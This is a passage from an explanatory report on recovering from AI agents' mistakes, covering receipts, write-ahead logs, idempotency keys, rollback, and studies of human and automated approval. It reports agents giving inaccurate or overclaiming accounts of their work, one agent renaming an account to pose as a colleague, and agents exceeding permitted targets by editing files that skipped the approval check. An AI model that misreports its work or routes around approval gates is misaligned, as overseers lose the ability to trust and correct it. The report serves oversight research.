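Actions are even harder to hold back when an agent works by clicking. An outbox can store a request to send a particular message to a particular address, but a click on "Send" has no effect until it reaches the application. Cordon rejects tools that can't describe their effects, or records them as outside its protection.

Some tasks can't continue without a real reply. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer before it can learn whether the other side accepts. *Atomix* makes hotel and flight reservations immediately, partly so that the agent receives real confirmations, and cancels the reservations if the task fails. Releasing a fully checked outbox can also fail halfway, for example if the charge succeeds and the email server then refuses the message.

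Holding actions back can also slow tasks down. When Cordon's tests included the wait for approval, approving every risky action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting every risky action lowered it to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped sooner. These runs used fixed approval policies, whereas a manager who is at lunch could add an hour. If Cedar's subscription lapses at noon, holding the charge until one o'clock may cut off a customer who wanted to renew, so each action in an outbox needs a deadline as well as a check.

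## What logs and receipts must record for recovery

Suppose an agent charges Maple $1,200 for a renewal that the manager wanted for Cedar, and the manager finds out the next morning. Someone needs the payment processor's transaction number to refund the charge and the old renewal date to restore Maple's record. If the manager approved the charge, they'll also want to know whether the approval prompt named Maple.

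All four ways of containing mistakes depend on such records. A person's approval protects a company only if the action that ran matches the one the person approved. Developers can count an automated approver's misses only if they know what it allowed. Reversal needs old values and identifiers. An outbox that restarts after a crash needs a record of which emails it has already released, or it may send them twice.

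### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The message an agent writes at the end of a task omits most of what the agent did, even though it is the most convenient record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with action logs from 5,115 real programming sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

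These figures don't show that the agents concealed anything, because a good summary leaves out routine file reads. But the proportions were no different in sessions that a person later had to correct, so readers can't tell from a sparse summary that a session went wrong.

Agents can also claim too much in their messages. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found.

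A full transcript of every function call and reply is better evidence than a summary, but it can't contain a confirmation that never arrived. It also usually comes from the agent's *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools. In all 16 agent frameworks audited in *Hearsay* (2026), only the harness wrote the record. Readers could identify what went wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record. To detect the rest, an investigator needs a second record from another system, such as the payment processor.

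### The contents of a receipt

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, lists what a receipt must contain: the action and its parameters, the session, the identities involved, the decision and the rule behind it, any approver, the outcome and a signature. These fields let an auditor check who allowed each action. For recovery, a receipt also needs the prior value, the outside system's identifier and the compensating action, none of which the list explicitly requires.

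Here is a receipt for the mistaken charge, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's request | "Renew Cedar's subscription" |
| Action | process_renewal, subscription 4417, $1,200 |
| Target | Subscription 4417, which the billing system lists under Maple |
| Prior value | Renewal date 14 December 2026, no payment for the new term |
| Approver and exact text | The manager, at 10:14:05: "Charge $1,200 to renew subscription 4417?" |
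| Result | The payment processor confirmed the charge at 10:14:09 |
| External identifier | Payment 88213 |
| Idempotency key | 7f3a-renewal |
| Compensating action | Refund payment 88213 in full, with the finance manager's approval |

A colleague who knew nothing about the renewal could find and repair the mistake from this receipt. The request names Cedar, but the billing system lists the subscription under Maple. The prompt showed only a number, so the manager might have missed the mistake even by looking more carefully. The software should take the target's name from the billing system, because an agent that had confused the two customers might write "Cedar".

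The software must also save the payment number when it makes the charge. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system that doesn't record such identifiers as it acts cannot implement rollback later, even in principle. A person could still search the processor's records for a $1,200 payment, but might find several on a busy day.

The approval field needs the exact text and values because "approved" alone doesn't show what the person approved. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has none covering that recipient and attachment. The email therefore violates the firm's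 policy, though the user may well have wanted to send it.

For another email in the example, three systems hold matching records. The agent's log lists a permission. The server has a record that a person approved that permission for this recipient and attachment. The mail system recorded delivery of the same file to the same address, identifying the file by its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do.

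### Why the log entry comes first

If the software logs a charge only after the processor replies, a crash in between leaves no trace of it. Databases avoid this problem with a *write-ahead log*, in which they describe a change before making it. After a crash, they use the log to finish or cancel incomplete work. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, apply the idea to agents at Meta:

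1. The model proposes an action, and the software writes this intention to a log that survives a crash.
2. One or more checkers, which can be fixed rules or language models, read the intention and log their votes.
3. A separate program counts the votes and logs a decision to proceed or abort.
4. If the decision is to proceed, another program carries out the action and logs the result.

RAC, the compensation system described earlier, also logs each call before running it. After a crash, somebody investigating the $1,200 charge can check the log for a decision to proceed and a result. If there is no decision, the software never sent the charge. If there is a result, they know how the attempt ended. If there is a decision but no result, the charge may or may not have gone through, and only the processor's records can show which. The investigator can use the early log entry to identify the charge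 they need to look for.

LogAct doesn't automatically repeat an unfinished action, because the first attempt may have worked. When the program restarts, it logs the restart. The model then reads the history, proposes ways to inspect the outside system, and suggests how to continue or repair any damage. These proposals go through the same checkers as any other action. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean recovery, because a model has to infer what happened.

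Logging every step took little storage in the tests. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of which were the model's standing instructions.

### Idempotency keys and reworded requests

A program can often resolve a lost acknowledgement by resending the request with the same idempotency key. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to do this within 24 hours of the original request. If they have no result by then, they should stop retrying and find out the outcome another way.

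The deadline matters because payment systems keep keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company can delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. Chargebee, a subscription-billing company, keeps keys for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. If an agent using Chargebee waits an hour for a manager to approve a retry, the key no longer protects the customer from a second charge.

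Keys also depend on the retry matching the original. An ordinary program can resend a stored request, but an agent may write a new one. If the agent creates a new key, the processor treats the retry as a separate payment. If it keeps the key but changes the amount, Stripe returns an error, which prevents a second charge but doesn't show what happened to the first. Computing the key from the request doesn't solve the problem, because a regenerated request may be worded differently and produce a different key, as Wang and colleagues note.

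Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when a program restores an agent to an earlier point after a payment. In their example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob using a random reference number. A later step crashes, and the program restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Duplicate actions occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore. The researchers used one fairly small model and simulated services, and deliberately placed the restore point before the irreversible action. The test therefore shows how duplicates arise but gives little evidence of how often they would occur in ordinary work.

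Developers can prevent this by having the harness generate the key instead of the model. The harness can save the key in the log with the complete request before sending anything, then resend that saved request if no reply arrives. Zheng and colleagues propose an additional check after a restore. A second model would compare the new request with the log, ignore differences in reference numbers and times, and return the recorded result if the amount and recipient matched. They haven't tested this checker, and it could mistake a legitimate second purchase for a repeat, such as when a customer wants two identical $1,200 licences.

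### Rewinding the agent

Many agent programs can save a *checkpoint* and return to it after a mistake. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what five of these programs restore and how long they keep checkpoints by default.

| Program | What it restores | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and place in the workflow | No limit |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | No limit unless the developer sets one |
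| Hermes | Project files and the latest conversation turn | 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in total |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | No limit |
| E2B | Files and running programs in an isolated environment | Until somebody deletes them |

None of these restores a payment processor or a customer's inbox. If LangGraph returns to a checkpoint before a charge, it runs the later steps again, including calls to outside functions. The agent's restored state has no record of the charge, but the customer has still paid. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks, and none guaranteed that an outside action would take effect exactly once.

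Rewinding an agent can also leave the original problem in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they analysed. They also describe a separately published run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question through the company chat. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state from before the renaming would have left the account with the wrong name.

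*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's conversation and project files together, to the same moment. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, which the system adds to the restored conversation. The system takes the steps before the checkpoint from its log without running them again, so it won't repeat a charge made before that point. It can't undo anything outside the project's files, so a charge made after the checkpoint still stands, and the agent may learn of it only from its own note. AgentRewind improved success on 82 engineering assignments.

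*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to an outside database. The Planarian system places a program called a *proxy* between the agent and the database. In a single transaction, the proxy saves the rows that a request will affect, makes the change, and records which rows it touched. To return to a checkpoint, Planarian reverses the later changes from last to first, then restores the agent's files and running programs. It rejects any request it can't make reversible. On 50 database tasks, it added about 3% to the total time.

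Planarian can restore the agent's files, programs and database records to the same point in time only if nobody else changes those records in the meantime. Otherwise, restoring a saved row could erase a colleague's later edit. The prototype also supports only SQL databases, which many business programs use. It could restore the renewal date in such a database but not refund the charge, and its rule against irreversible requests would stop the agent from sending the email.

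A safe restore must also account for permissions the agent has already used. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare supplier L and tries to merge that work into the current task. If the software checks only the restored workspace, it may ask for the same approval again or authorise payment to L as well.

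Their solution keeps a record that the agent can't edit and links each call x to the real action q(x) it refers to. If the approval call reappears as x′ after a restore, then

q(x′) = q(x),

and the software reuses the existing approval. They prove that these links are necessary. Two records can contain the same calls, actions and approvals but require opposite decisions, depending on which call refers to which action. This is also how a harness could tell a repeated charge from a second licence: it would record whether each request belongs to an existing purchase or a new one.

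Given this record and the purchasing rules, the checker finds every safe way to continue or proves that none exists. The proof assumes that every function call passes through trusted software and that somebody has written the rules and possible outcomes in a form the checker can use. The method prevents the software from authorising both suppliers, but it doesn't undo a payment to R or establish whether R received the money.

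### What signatures and payment mandates prove

A *digital signature* lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text and that the text hasn't changed since. If the approval is signed with the manager's key and the result with the payment processor's key, an auditor can establish which account authorised the charge and what the processor reported. The signatures don't show that the charge was right, since both could be valid on a receipt for charging Maple instead of Cedar.

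The value of a signed receipt also depends on who signs it, because an agent with its own signing key can sign a false account of what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt. In the proposed system, Sello, the agent shows the service an authorisation token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service signs a receipt, encrypts the contents so that only the owner can read them, and adds it to a public log. The owner can then find and check the receipt without trusting the agent or the company running it.

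Sello can't produce a receipt for an action that bypasses the participating services, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to join. The standard receipt is of limited use for recovery because it contains only hashes of the request and reply. Somebody with a copy of the reply can confirm that it is genuine, but nobody can extract payment number 88213 from its hash. The owner still needs a private log or an extra field for that number.

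A *payment mandate* is a signed permission to pay that the user gives before the agent acts. A mandate for "one renewal of Cedar's subscription, at most $1,200, by 31 December" could stop the charge to Maple if the payment system checks the customer against it, whereas one for "renewals up to $1,200" would allow the charge. The payment system also has to record when the agent uses a one-time mandate, because rewinding the agent can restore its copy of the mandate to unused. Even a precise mandate can't prove that the manager read or understood it. Zhao and colleagues make the point about understanding for approvals generally.

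### Tampering, privacy and retention

Designers often protect a log by linking its entries. If eᵢ is an entry and H computes a hash, each stored code is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes its code and the code of every later entry. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so an outside party needs a copy of a recent one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system that signs agents' requests to outside services and sends each service the latest code. The system records which agent acted, on whose authority, what it acted on and the outcome, and signs these records with a key the agent doesn't hold. An administrator can still switch the system off, but this leaves a detectable gap. The system labels file edits as reported by the agent's own software because it can't observe them directly.

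Linking entries doesn't reveal an action that never entered the log. If an agent sends two emails with permission and a third without it, but logs only the first two, its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only two, so no examination of the log can reveal the third. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which linked entries in a harness's own log exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

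Companies should therefore compare the agent's log with an independent record and look for entries missing from either one. A payment that appears only in the processor's records may have bypassed the log, while one that appears only in the agent's log may have failed or never happened. The agent also needs its own account, because otherwise a mismatch may come from someone else's actions. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the mail system shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person using the same account could have sent the fourth.

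The details needed for recovery also create a privacy risk. A receipt for a changed address contains the old address, and a log of outgoing email may contain everything the agent wrote. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record keep only the fields needed for checking, with limits on access and retention. Stripe advises against putting email addresses or other personal identifiers in idempotency keys. Hashes offer weak protection for predictable values, because anyone who can guess a customer's email address can compute its hash and look for a match.

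Companies need to keep undo information for longer than it usually takes to notice a mistake. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints, so after a busy week it could have deleted the copy somebody needs. Retention periods should also differ by type of record. For example, a company could delete the full text of routine emails after a month but keep payment numbers for as long as it can issue refunds, unless the law requires it to keep records longer.

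Losing a record can also make an authorised action look unauthorised. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorisation server's log. An auditor finds no record of permission for an email the agent sent during that hour, but can't conclude that the agent lacked permission.

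## Whether people catch dangerous actions at the approval prompt

A receipt can prove that a manager approved a $1,200 charge to subscription 4417, but not that they noticed the subscription belonged to Maple. The earlier renewal example was based on the assumption that a manager would catch 70% of wrong charges when asked to approve them. In experiments, people have caught between about 14% and 76% of errors, depending on what they had to check, how common the errors were and how the software described them.

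### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode, the automated approver in Claude Code, judged the same commands.

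The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
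| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, and users would have had to answer every prompt. If the two made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so the commands that were hard for the model were apparently hard for people too.

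These figures cover only dangerous commands, so an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has not published how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, and shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers reliable.

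The study is strong evidence about people clicking through command prompts while programming, but weaker evidence about a manager approving a renewal. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose from a bad approval, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made some more careful. They also had to work out what a typed command would do, while a manager who reads "Charge Maple $1,200?" only has to notice an unexpected name. Auto mode's 89% may not carry over to renewals either, because the danger is visible in the text of a clearly dangerous command but not in the number 4417.

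If managers caught only 13.6% of wrong charges, the prompt in the renewal example would prevent an expected loss of $3.26 instead of $16.80, which is still more than its assumed $2 cost. If they caught only 5%, as testers did late in a session, the prompt would cost more than it saved.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. On its own, this rate is weak evidence that many users approve prompts by reflex. If only one command in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Users who reject 3% may be stopping some harmless commands and still missing the dangerous ones.

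Users evidently read the plans that Claude presents for approval, since they reject 39% of them. But a programmer can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous step.

Prompts can also fail because users stop seeing them or can't understand them. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the failure in 105 of the 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains, and even an attentive user can't judge that from the prompt.

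Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

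This comparison concerns real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier tasks. The percentages also cover only the sessions that the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.72 with auto mode, which reverses the order. Many users also had standing permissions, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody saw at a prompt.

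### Checking an agent that uses a computer

No study of agents that click through websites and office programs has been as large as the one with 1,053 testers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three smaller studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

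In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Magentic-UI had plan review and approval prompts, but the person and the agent together still got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. One person doing the pizza task read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed this, but the basket held only two.

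The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process easy to see while hiding errors in how the agent carried it out.

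For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

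Judging by the published averages, this small improvement came only from people rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. People were checking finished answers, with about five minutes for each, so the results are weak evidence of how they would respond to a short prompt before a payment. But a manager could also gain false confidence from a prompt with a row of green ticks.

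*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. When supervising, people avoided ten of the 16 deceptive designs more often than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. They avoided pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

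Operator may account for much of this result. In an earlier phase without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on the five where Operator had left the decision to the user, avoiding them between 25% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 91% for each of the others. However, only about 11 people supervised each design, and letting a video play only approximates approving a real request.

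Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product Operator had selected. In the renewal example, a manager who sees only the record the agent has opened might confirm that the price and date are right without checking that the record is Cedar's.

### Why careful-looking checks miss errors

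People can also miss an error while looking for one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied tests caught in two, and had a hidden error that the tests did not catch in the other two. People fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

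In 65 of the 71 cases, people had checked something beyond the required tests, but only 35 of these checks could have exposed the error. In five of those 35, people produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise what it meant. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Similarly, even a careful check of a renewal's amount won't show a manager whether it is for the right customer.

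Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it is a problem for approval prompts, because a good agent will usually have been right many times before it is wrong.

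Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the gain. A company could test whether feedback helps by occasionally planting a harmless mistake in a prompt and telling the approver afterwards whether they caught it.

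### Fewer and clearer questions

People who favour human approval can accept all these results and still want a prompt before payments and outgoing messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness. It also describes alternatives to constant yes-or-no prompts, such as reviewing the plan beforehand and flagging irreversible actions. On this view, approval fails when prompts come too often and with too little explanation, and designers can fix both problems.

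Asking for approval less often should help people catch mistakes. It tires them less, and if the software removes only harmless requests, mistakes make up a larger share of those that remain. For example, if one of an agent's 100 actions is wrong and the software asks about only ten, including the wrong one, the approver has to find one mistake in ten prompts instead of one in 100.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and asked the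 person about the other ten. This group blocked 53.9%, so removing almost half of the prompts didn't help. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Both groups did far better than the 1,053 testers. Two likely reasons are that every prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount involved, and that unwanted actions were common. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed an unrequested public post about the user's trip. Excluding the phone call, which many users would probably welcome, they blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

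A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9. But when the agent asked about an action nobody had requested, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The study can't show why. People who have just written rules may feel that the risk is already under control.

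The evidence for clearer prompts is better. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt. In one unsafe request, the agent asks to send an auditor a file it has built from the raw invoices, although the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. The recipient is correct and the file's name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the approver no reason to object.

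| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact function and inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

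Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups was small and may be due to chance. People shown the consequence also blocked more harmless requests. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would reject about 18 harmless requests for each unsafe one they stopped. Hostile text that an agent reads can also lead it to propose actions that look legitimate and can mislead even a careful approver.

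The extra reading time is a reason to ask for approval less often. Fifty prompts a day at 33 seconds each would take almost half an hour, which few users would tolerate, but three would take less than two minutes.

One advantage of reviewing the plan first is that people already seem willing to do it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its finished work, but rarely watched it as it ran. How careful they were depended on the task. One read every line of code intended for serious use, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly found that how closely people monitor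 an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, and practical limits such as time and fatigue.

But Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done what it said. An agent with a good plan can still charge the wrong customer, so a person or a program also has to check the customer's name before the payment.

There is less direct evidence that better-timed prompts help people catch dangerous actions. Zhou and colleagues found that checks during a task saved time, but they didn't measure whether the checks helped people catch rare, serious mistakes. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read more carefully when prompts are rare and the stakes are obvious, which Anthropic's study didn't test.

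### An experiment that could settle it

The studies so far differ in how common errors were as well as in what people had to check.

| What people checked | How common errors were | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commands during programming (1,053 people) | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Code with hidden errors (36 people) | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Actions with a short description (20 people) | Half | 45% |
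| Finished answers from a browser agent (12 people) | Half | 54% |
| Actions in a simulated day, all needing approval (34 people) | Seven in 18 | 60% |
| Actions shown with their consequences (20 people) | Half | 76% |

The lowest detection rate comes from the study in which errors were rarest, as they are in real work. But that study also used typed commands, which are harder to understand than a sentence about a payment, so comparing the studies can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. Nobody has yet tested people on a few plainly worded prompts about their own work, with errors as rare as they are in practice.

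A company could run that test with an agent that handles renewals, refunds and customer emails. It would randomly assign employees to different methods:

- a prompt before every change
- a prompt only before payments, deletions and messages, naming the customer and the amount
- the same prompt after the employee has reviewed the plan
- an automated approver alone
- an automated approver, with a prompt for payments, deletions and messages

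The software would occasionally put a wrong customer, amount or recipient into a proposed action, then cancel the action whatever the employee or automated approver decided. Some planted mistakes should be actions nobody requested, and others should be requested actions on the wrong record, which may be harder for an automated approver to catch. The company would also need to count the harmless actions each method blocked and measure the time employees spent.

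Rare mistakes make such an experiment slow. If one prompt in 200 contains a planted mistake, an employee who sees five prompts a day will see a planted mistake about every 40 working days. With one planted mistake per person, the company would need roughly 100 employees per group to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 14% and 30%. It could also randomly vary how often planted mistakes appear. If people caught rare and common mistakes at the same rate, researchers could trust shorter studies that plant mistakes more often.

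The most useful number would be the share of the automated approver's misses that employees caught. In Anthropic's study, that share was six in 116, or about 5%. If clear, infrequent prompts raised it to half for charges to the wrong customer, the prompts would be worth keeping alongside the automated approver. If the share stayed near 5%, the company would do better to spend the money on delaying payments and making refunds easy.

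## Whether an automated checker can tell what the user authorised

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers, but a $1,200 charge to Maple is harder to judge. The charge is correct if the manager asked to renew Maple's subscription and wrong if they asked to renew Cedar's. To tell these cases apart, an automated approver needs a rule (what the user permits) and a fact (whose subscription the charge will renew).

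Instructions often don't specify exactly what they cover. A programmer who says "clean up my branches" wants the agent to delete old lines of work from a code project, but might mean only the copies on their own computer or also the shared ones that colleagues use. Anthropic instructs its approver not to treat this request as permission to delete a batch of branches, but an approver that always required an exact list would block much of what people ask for.

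### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent without checking whether it covered that action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the approver treated this as permission to overwrite shared history. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error. For example, an approver might treat a manager's approval of one refund as covering a second refund to another customer.

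These errors contributed to the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. This is unsurprising, because new wording can make an approver stricter or more lenient but can't supply a limit the user never stated.

Vague instructions also make agents attempt more wrong actions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine software-operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways, with no approval gate. When the instruction named the exact target and the agent acted, the agent did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When the instruction could refer to several targets (for example, "the old one"), this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong target 75.1% of the time. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect shared or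 live systems (64.0%) as when it would not (65.5%). The models were small and are now old, so current agents probably do better. But wrong-target actions are still likely to be most common when instructions are vague, which is also when the user's words are least useful to an approver judging what the user authorised.

### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on such instructions in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some name a single item, while others are as vague as a request to deal with "the stale jobs". For every request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. Permitted and forbidden items often looked alike. For example, two jobs might come from the same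 ticket but have different owners.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them were outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

Many of the forbidden actions that auto mode missed were never sent to the approver. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, where the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it edited the list instead. It made 93 such edits, 51 of which went beyond what was permitted. In the stored-file tasks, where such edits were most common, auto mode missed 78 of 84 forbidden actions (92.9%).

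If s is the share of dangerous actions that skip the approver, and m is the miss rate on those it checks, the overall miss rate is

M = s + (1 − s) × m.

Here s is 51/142, or 36%, and m is 64/91, or 70%, so the overall miss rate is 81%. Even a perfect approver would have missed the 36% never sent for review. A company can reduce s without a better model by sending more kinds of action for review. In Claude Cowork, for example, each function a user sets to "Always allow" can increase s, because most of those functions run without a check.

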